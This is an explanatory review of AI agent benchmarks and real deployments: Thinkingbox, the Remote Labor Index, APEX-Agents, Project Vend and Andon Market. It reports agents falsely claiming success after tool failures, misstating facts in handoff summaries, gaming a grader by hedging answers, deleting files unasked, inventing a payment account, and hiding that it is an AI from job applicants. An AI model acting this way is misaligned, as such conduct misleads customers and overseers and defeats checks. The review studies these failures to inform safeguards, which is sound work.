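For most models, Li and colleagues publish a pass^20 that is higher than the strict count in this table. They report 17.6% for Kimi-K3 and 10.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, for example. Their formula raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task that an agent solved 19 times in 20 still counts as 0.36 of a task (0.95^20). Claude Opus 5 scores 47.5% on both measures, so its lead over these models is larger on the strict count than in the published figures.

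Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs for the shop and 8% for the insurer. Retail was the easiest domain on average and insurance the hardest. The researchers suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures. Opus 4.6's gap is so extreme that its setup may have contributed. In a side test on short coding problems, the researchers could not verify the Claude models' settings, and Opus 4.6 gave unusually repetitive answers.

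That side test also shows that coding scores are a poor guide to performance on office work. Eight models scored between 91% and 95% on the coding problems but between 19% and 66.5% on the business requests.

### Failures cluster on particular requests

Claude Opus 5's failures cluster on particular requests. It solved 241 of the 507 requests on all twenty attempts, and the 106 it never solved account for 62% of its failed runs. If every request had been equally hard, with a 66.5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of twenty successes in a row would have been 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and the model would probably not have solved even one request every time.

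The type of business explains very little of this. If the requests within each domain were equally hard, Opus 5's success rates in the five domains would give an overall pass^20 of only about 0.3%. The big differences are between individual requests, so a rule such as "the agent handles retail and people handle insurance" would miss most of the pattern.

Kimi-K3's failures were spread much more widely across requests. It solved more requests at least once than any other model did, and only 14% of its failed attempts were on requests it never solved. On the 408 requests it solved on some attempts but not others, it succeeded a little over half the time.

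A company could apply the same method to its own work by running a sample of past requests twenty times each in a copy of its systems. With an agent like Opus 5, it could give the agent the kinds of request that succeed every time, leave those that never succeed to staff, and require approval for the rest. With Kimi-K3, about four fifths of the requests would need approval, so the agent would save much less work. Li and colleagues estimate that a successful run cost about 13 cents with GPT-5.4 and 48 cents with Opus 5, not counting the cost of any damage from failed runs.

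Twenty successes out of twenty are still weak evidence for high-stakes work, since an agent that succeeds only 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing this. New requests also won't be identical to the ones the company tested, which is a harder problem. Clustering is useful only if staff or software can tell in advance which group a new request belongs to, and the researchers don't report what the never-solved requests have in common. Asking the agent how confident it is may not help much, since most agents' confidence ratings in the Princeton study were a poor guide to which airline tasks they would fail.

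One model can sometimes solve requests that another never does. Kimi-K3 failed all twenty attempts on only 31 requests, so it must have solved at least 75 of the 106 that Opus 5 never solved. Those 75 can therefore be done, unlike some of the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench. But Kimi-K3 might succeed on them only occasionally, so someone would still have to check its work.

Some newer models also appear to be more consistent than older ones, which the Princeton study largely did not find. GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all twenty runs on 75% of requests, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. This helps buyers only partly, because Astra solved 103 more requests than GPT-5.4 in every run but also failed 102 more in every run, and its average success rate was lower.

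### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four types:

| Type | Average share of a model's failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool problem without recovery | 79.9% | The agent ignores the error and tells Wright he has access |
| Wrong change to the records | 10.3% | The agent grants a customer a third payment extension when the limit is two |
| Incomplete answer | 7.0% | The agent closes the ticket for a late parcel that is still stuck, and stops mid-sentence |
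| No change made | 2.9% | The agent reports on a missing parcel but doesn't put the ticket on hold |

Tool problems include failed lookups and unmet conditions as well as error messages. They make up 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's. However, the researchers gave each run only one label and checked for tool problems first, so a run with a failed lookup and a wrong refund would count as a tool problem. The 80% figure shows that most failed runs contain a tool problem the agent did not resolve, but that problem may not always have caused the failure.

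In the payment case, every tool worked. The agent looked up the customer's history, noted in the ticket that she had already had two extensions in twelve months, and granted a third anyway. The billing software accepted it. A limit on extensions in that software would have stopped the mistake without any improvement in the model.

Most failures are hard to see from the conversation. Of 79,853 failed runs by twelve models, 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 81% the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and in 67% the last tool response contained no explicit error either. About 43% of the failed runs left a change in the records that should not have been there.

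### When agents report success after a failure

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, isolated the moment when Wright's agent went wrong. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Six models then wrote replies to the user under three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 replies:

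| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose what did not work | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The instruction to disclose failures cut Claude Sonnet 5's false claims from 34% to 3%, but it cut those of NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 only from 26.5% to 20.5%. The four-field form brought every model to 2% or below. The form takes little effort to try, but Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which of the two caused the drop.

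In four fifths of the tasks, the user pressured the agent, for instance by demanding a choice between fixed answers or asking it to hide the failure. The 22.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents misreport failures in ordinary use. Among the first three models tested, false claims reached 85% when the user forced a choice but were close to zero when the request was neutral. The study also had no tasks in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether the form would make agents doubt work that had succeeded.

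Wright put no pressure on his agent, and the tool clearly reported an error, so pressure can't be the whole explanation. The way a tool fails also matters. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents invented answers in up to 38% of runs when they received partial data, but mostly gave honest reports when a tool refused outright.

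These results suggest that companies should first make their tools report failures clearly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports this. Agents invented a value or an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, mostly when nothing in the tool's response indicated a failure. Adding one sentence that told agents how to report a failure reduced these fabrications about tenfold. None of the nine production prompts the researchers audited contained such an instruction.

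Having another model read the conversation is a weak safeguard. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed runs on a successor to τ-bench. In the domains where only the agent could change records, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. Confident closing messages misled the model judges, whose best discrimination score in detecting these false claims was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

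### Corrupt success

A run can also leave the right records and still be unacceptable, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls corrupt success. The researchers, from the travel-technology company Amadeus, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. The agent had to reach the correct result and also meet six conditions: follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

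In one run, a passenger with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found she was a regular member, but when it later passed the case to a human colleague, it described her as a Gold member in its summary. The run got full marks because GPT-5 had correctly left the database unchanged. But a colleague who trusted the summary could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to, and escalation would then have failed as a safeguard.

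In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flight but told the passenger that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one condition, as did 76% to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. On the shop tasks, GPT-5's pass^4 fell from 58% to 24% when the researchers required all six conditions to be met. This stricter rule could also change the choice of model. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary shop success (68% versus 61%) but lower under the stricter rule (16% versus 27%).

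GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, but this doesn't show how many violations it missed. The rule also treats all violations alike, so an unsupported remark about cancellations counts as much as charging a customer $209 instead of $69.

Some cases reveal faults in the benchmark. In one, GPT-5 correctly refused several forbidden changes and offered the passenger, a simulated user, a new booking that the policy allowed. The passenger accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The run passed only because the agent never made the booking, which the test would have marked as a failure.

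*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reported a much lower figure: only 1% to 5% of successful airline runs broke any of the policy clauses that the researchers had turned into software rules. The definitions probably explain much of the difference. A forbidden change usually leaves the database wrong, so the run fails, but Cao and colleagues also counted false statements, which leave no trace in the database. The models differed as well, and an earlier test of a smaller model found violations in 17 of 98 successful runs.

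Newer models still have the problem. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, the agent broke a procedural rule in 254 of the 921 runs that reached the required outcomes, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcome most often, but it broke a rule in 36% of those runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The share rose from 11% on the easiest tasks to 45% on the hardest.

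An invalid tool call that an agent later corrects is usually less serious, because rejected calls waste time and money but don't necessarily harm a customer. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, following unchecked plans, succeeded on 94% of tasks in one benchmark, although only 47% of its runs had no invalid tool calls.

Thinkingbox can also count corrupt successes as passes, because most of its tasks are scored without checking the agent's final message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could update the records correctly, misinform the customer and still pass. A company that copied their method would also need to read a sample of messages from successful runs.

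### How closely Thinkingbox resembles office work

The researchers based the requests on confidential cases from real support desks but invented all the people and records. They inspected every task by hand and excluded requests with more than one defensible outcome. This exclusion makes scoring clear but removes a difficult part of many jobs. The researchers don't claim that the collection represents business work in general.

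The strict scoring also treats minor errors the same as serious ones. In the missing-parcel example, the customer asked for the status of her ticket, got an accurate answer and thanked the agent, but the run failed because the agent did not put the ticket on hold, as the policy required. Technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, also count as failures. Claude Opus 5's 66.5% therefore does not measure the share of customers who would have been satisfied.

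The simulated user is more cooperative than many real ones. It never deliberately misremembers a detail, changes its mind or loses patience. However, it sometimes invents things. The researchers had two models audit 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they sampled and found no such claims in the 60 unflagged replies they checked, so the true rate may be closer to 3%.

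The models flagged 10.4% of the simulated user's replies in conversations with GPT-5.4, but 1.7% in those with Opus 5. If the simulated user spoiled just 3% of runs at random, even a flawless agent would pass all twenty attempts on only 54% of requests (0.97^20). GPT-5.4's count of 128 requests solved every time may therefore understate its consistency.

The results include no Google models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Scores can change quickly with new releases. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 requests in all twenty attempts, compared with 70 for Opus 4.6.

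### Training on the checks

The same checks can also improve a model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The model earned a reward only when it passed the hidden checks. The researchers chose 187 tasks that were not in the benchmark and that the model already solved some of the time, because a model learns little from tasks it always fails or always solves.

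The model's pass@1 on the 507 benchmark requests rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, higher than the scores of Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The gain was largest for the bank's IT desk, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and small for the shop, where the model already did better. Training only a small set of added parameters raised the older Qwen3.6-27B's pass@1 from 32.9% to 53.2%.

This is promising for a company with a well-defined workflow, because a fairly small open model can catch up with much larger ones. But someone first has to build a realistic copy of the workflow and define the correct result for each training task. The researchers trained and tested the models in the same sandbox, so the gains may not carry over to a company with different tools and policies. They also don't report pass^20 for the trained models, so it isn't clear whether training made the models dependable on more requests or only made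 them succeed more often on requests they still sometimes fail.

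## Freelance projects and professional assignments

The requests in Thinkingbox each take a few actions and leave records that software can check. Much professional work instead produces a drawing, video or report, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can produce such work to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and by November 2026 the best did so on 41.3%.

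### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is built mostly from jobs that clients had already paid for. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They collected about 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 categories that include architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The typical (median) project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

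Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets only the brief and the files. In one project from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement. The agent receives the brief and a recording of the voice-over, and must deliver a video that matches the words.

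Three trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is worse than, as good as or better than the professional's. The project counts as automated if the majority finds the agent's work at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

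The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems because nearly all the work failed at launch. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.942). The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The newest scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists four models. The project counts below follow from the percentages.

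| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

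With 240 projects, a score near 21% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The one-project difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore too small to show that either is better, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

In June 2026, the index still suggested that agents had stalled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, presented it to human-resources managers as a new Scale AI benchmark on which the best agent scored 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, advised companies to use agents to speed up work that a person still reviews, not to replace the person. Within weeks, Fable 5 had almost quadrupled the top score. The advice may still be sound, but any company plans based on the 4% figure would have been out of date by the summer.

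Better models may not explain the whole rise, because the setup also improved. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also added a second agent that inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. They found that this critic improved the work but don't say by how much. They compared new models in the new setup with old models in the old one, so we can't tell from the published scores how much each change contributed.

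### What goes wrong

At launch, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' complaints into four groups. A single piece of work could have several of these problems:

- Poor quality (45.6% of deliverables), such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes or robotic voice-overs
- Missing parts (35.7%), such as a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes
- Unusable files (17.6%), including corrupt or empty ones
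- Inconsistencies (14.8%), such as a house that looks different from one view to the next

An ordinary script could catch some of these problems by checking whether a file opens and how long a video runs, then return the work to the agent before any client sees it. Poor quality was the most common problem, and it is harder to check automatically.

The Center for AI Safety's examples from mid-2026 contain subtler faults. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 presented the job as done, but it had made its attractive picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only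 at the picture would not discover the fault until a builder tried to use the model.

The length of a project is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. Success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased, unlike in METR's measurements, which mostly cover software tasks. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager therefore can't make delegation safe just by giving agents the short projects.

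### Finance, consulting and law in simulated offices

Freelance work often starts from a few files, but an analyst or lawyer inside a firm may have to find the right figure among hundreds of documents and emails. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, built the benchmark *APEX-Agents* for this kind of work (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each team spent five to ten days writing the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real project would produce. The agent can search all of these files, about 166 per project, use office programs and run code, but it has no web access.

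The original version had 480 tasks. In one short task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in one valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. Professionals who had not written the tasks worked through a sample of 96 and needed about 1.4 hours per task.

An agent passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion on a list, which usually has about four. Another model grades the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 747 test judgments. Automatic grading works well here because most criteria concern specific facts and 422 of the 480 tasks end in a message rather than a file.

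Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times in January 2026. These are the results for four of their eight agents:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

As in Thinkingbox, failures clustered on particular tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never solved about 63% of the tasks. On the rest, it succeeded in roughly two runs out of three (24.0 / 36.7 = 0.65), so a firm would have had to check each answer even there. About a third of this model's runs failed but met some of the criteria, and a person might have been able to finish the work.

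Agents also deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although no task called for it. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, or about one in 180 of its runs. Denying agents permission to delete files would have prevented this without making any task harder.

By July 2026, agents had started to gain points on the APEX-Agents benchmark by giving several answers. The grader checked only whether the correct figure appeared, so an agent that calculated a valuation with both the mean and the median could pass without choosing between them. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". They cut the benchmark to 240 tasks, made sure each task's files supported only one correct answer, and gave hedged answers no credit. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score under the new grading, even though their instructions warned them not to hedge.

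In this version, the preferred method is often stated in an email or chat message. Agents knew that they might find it there, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched these messages in only about 15% of runs. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on the same tasks was almost 30 percentage points higher. Other models sometimes searched in one run and not in the next. A scaffold that fetched the relevant messages before the agent started would remove this source of inconsistency, though Bennett and colleagues did not test one.

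Scores on the revised version have risen quickly. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with a pass@1 of 68.6%. In late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. These scores are too close together to rank the three models. January's 24% can't be compared directly with these scores, because the revision made the tasks clearer and raised scores overall.

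Consistency has also improved, but it is still lower than the average score. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4 in September, at 56.3%, so even the most consistent agent failed at least one of four attempts on about 44% of the tasks. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives three runs per task for the current leaderboard, down from eight in January.

High scores on short answers also don't carry over to finished documents. In a test on Mercor's site, built with the legal AI company Harvey, agents write complete memos and mark up contracts, and the top score is 27.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of only 45.9%, so an agent can evidently do most of a job without finishing it.

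### Clients, revisions and the cost of checking

Neither the Remote Labor Index nor APEX-Agents lets the agent talk to a client. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require client contact and made sure that each brief was complete. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues told agents that they could not ask for help or clarification and had to attempt every task.

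This could bias the results in either direction. A single delivery may understate what an agent can achieve with feedback, since a real client might point out the crude prongs on the ring and get a good design on the second try. But real briefs are often vague, and an agent that never asks what the client means could do worse on them than on the index.

Work inside an organisation also depends on context that isn't in any brief. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on jobs its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

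The index also counts only one result per project, so the 41.3% does not show whether Fable 5.2 would succeed on the same 99 projects every time. Neither benchmark tests an agent over months of work for one client, when an early mistake can spoil later jobs.

The automation rate also leaves out the cost of finding the bad results. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a professional if the agent fails. The client always pays for the agent's attempt (a) and for checking it (r), and pays the professional's price (h) only when the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability s, this saves money when:

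a + r < s × h

On a $200 project, at Fable 5.2's success rate, the attempt and the check must together cost less than about $83. At Fable 5's rate the limit was about $32, although the testers allowed that model to spend up to $150. The formula assumes that success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects and that the client never accepts bad work. The first assumption was too generous at launch, when Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

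Checking may also take a client longer than the 11.4 minutes it took the evaluators on average, because the evaluators had training and a professional's finished version to compare the work with. A client has neither, and would have to open the 3D model to discover that the bathroom picture was faked.

AI models cannot yet check this work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold so that its verdicts on older models matched human verdicts overall. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted everything the human evaluators did, at least 65% of the work it accepted was work they had rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose an agent, but not decide which of the agent's work to send to a client.

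## Shops and small businesses run by agents

A freelance project ends when the client accepts the file, but a shop keeps running and its mistakes carry over. An agent that prices an item too low loses money on every sale until it notices, and a customer who has talked it into one discount will probably ask for another. Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that looks for ways AI agents fail, have tested agents on this work with real goods and money. They began with a shop run from a fridge in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs then had agents run a store, a café and fifteen online companies. So far only the office shop has started to make money.

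### The first office shop

Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

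Some of this went well. Claudius quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk, started taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it, and refused requests for harmful items. But the shop lost money, for several reasons:

- Underpricing. Employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid.
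- Discounts. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it let many others use these to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.
- Missed profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- An invented payment account. For a time it told customers to send money to an account on the payment app Venmo that it had made up.

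Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and later announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The new policy existed only in its messages, and it could still issue codes.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never happened, where it was supposedly told that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Claudius went back to normal afterwards,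 and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's account of the second phase, describes a much better business. Claudius ended up with two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though it still could not reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. These were the main changes besides the model:

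| Change | Purpose | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery check before every quote for a new product | Stop low prices and unrealistic delivery dates | Among the most effective changes |
| Web browser and better search | Find real prices and compare suppliers | Helped the price check a lot |
| Purchase cost always visible | Prevent sales at a loss | Part of the improvement, not measured separately |
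| Customer records and payment links | Track orders and collect money before buying | Part of the improvement, not measured separately |
| Separate agent for clothing and other merchandise | Let Claudius concentrate on food and drink | Successful, with a decent profit on many items |
| AI manager | Set targets and control discounts | Little help, possibly a hindrance |

In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an early delivery date. The price check in phase two required it to research both before replying. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares this procedure to the checklists that help human employees avoid familiar mistakes.

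Anthropic put this procedure in the agent's instructions, so no software prevented Claudius from skipping it. Spending had a stronger control, because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person before every purchase. The shop's results therefore can't show what Claudius would have done if it had been able to pay on its own.

### How much credit the procedures deserve

Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and kept changing the tools and instructions while the shop was open. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made tungsten cubes easier to sell at a profit. The employees who shopped there also grew tired of asking for discounts. Any of these changes could have raised profits, and no second shop kept the old model and got only the new procedures.

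The best argument for the procedures is that they closely match the mistakes. An agent that can see that a cube cost $80 has a reason not to sell it for $60, whichever model it runs on. A better model might also have asked what the cube cost, but it would have had to ask every time. Similarly, an agent with a link to the shop's real account doesn't need to supply an account number from memory.

Anthropic's staff watched the shop for months, so their view that mandatory checks mattered deserves some weight. However, their evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from the newer models. Measuring that would require controlled tests that change the procedure but keep the same model. The newer models did not solve every problem, since the upgraded agent was still easy to fool.

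### A manager with the same blind spots

The AI manager was a second agent called Seymour Cash, running on the same model as Claudius. It set sales targets, received reports and decided on requests to give customers special treatment. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

The discount figures make the manager look more effective than it was. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount would have cost only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash.

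Two checks are much better than one only if they fail on different cases. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts one in ten bad deals, and a manager would also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad deal in a hundred gets past both. If the manager misses the same deals as the shopkeeper, one in ten still gets through, the same as without the manager.

One employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash cancelled the plan.

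Cash also made arithmetic errors that a spreadsheet would have prevented. In one message, it put sales at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights, the two agents exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

The merchandise agent, Clothius, worked better than Cash. It had its own products and design tools, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work was part of the reason. Clothius took over some of Claudius's work, while Cash mostly reviewed Claudius's decisions and shared the weaknesses that led to them.

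### How customers talked the agents into bad deals

Anthropic's employees got their way mostly through conversation, by asking repeatedly, proposing unusual contracts that sounded generous, or making claims that Claudius could not check. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for his favourite. Claudius accepted this without evidence and later announced that an employee named Mihir was now the shop's actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to overrule it.

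When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value.

When this testing slowed, Anthropic gave a machine to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the setups from both phases and found creative ways to get things for free. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent quickly. Saporiti, in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence, opens*, calls the result a "socialist" vending machine. Anthropic doesn't compare the losses under the two setups, so we can't tell from the newsroom test whether the new procedures made manipulation harder.

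There are reasons to doubt that they did. Anthropic suspects that models trained to be helpful make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In phase two, it added no new defences against deliberate tricks. A price check shows what an item costs, but not whether a vote took place or whether a customer is really an executive. A shop could take some of these decisions away from the agent, so that they would not depend on it recognising a trick. The checkout software could reject any price below the purchase cost, and the shop could accept changes of management only through a channel that customers can't write to.

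### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco with fewer restrictions. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that people greet customers and fill the shelves, but customers pick up a telephone and talk to Luna to buy something.

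Luna had its own card, so it could place orders without a person seeing them first, as one would have at Anthropic's shop. It bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shop front. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported problems with pay and stock in the first month. A rule that holds unusually large orders for approval would probably have caught the toilet covers, but not a pay decision that looks ordinary on its own.

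Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when applicants asked. Its stated reason was that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

The best-known episode came in August, when news outlets reported that an AI had fired a human for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

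Luna failed by doing nothing for months, although the headlines suggested an agent with too much power over a worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The company had also limited the effects of a bad decision. It legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't dismiss anyone alone.

Andon Labs had also made Luna the only way to pay, with no fallback for when the agent was unavailable. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop wasn't authorised to take any form of payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other and some messages got no reply. The mugs arrived broken. A better model might have written clearer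 emails, but an ordinary till would have completed the sale in a minute.

By August the shop had not made a profit. This is only weak evidence about what an agent could achieve, because Andon Labs never expected a profit, and the store's lead employee told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the store except marketing for Andon Labs. The publicity also affects sales, since some customers come just to see the AI. Luna acknowledged this in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after starting. Luna also wrote there that revenue was growing.

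Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, but its model has since changed. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the shop's tablet was displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2. The errors from the spring and summer may therefore not be typical of how the shop runs now.

### The Stockholm café

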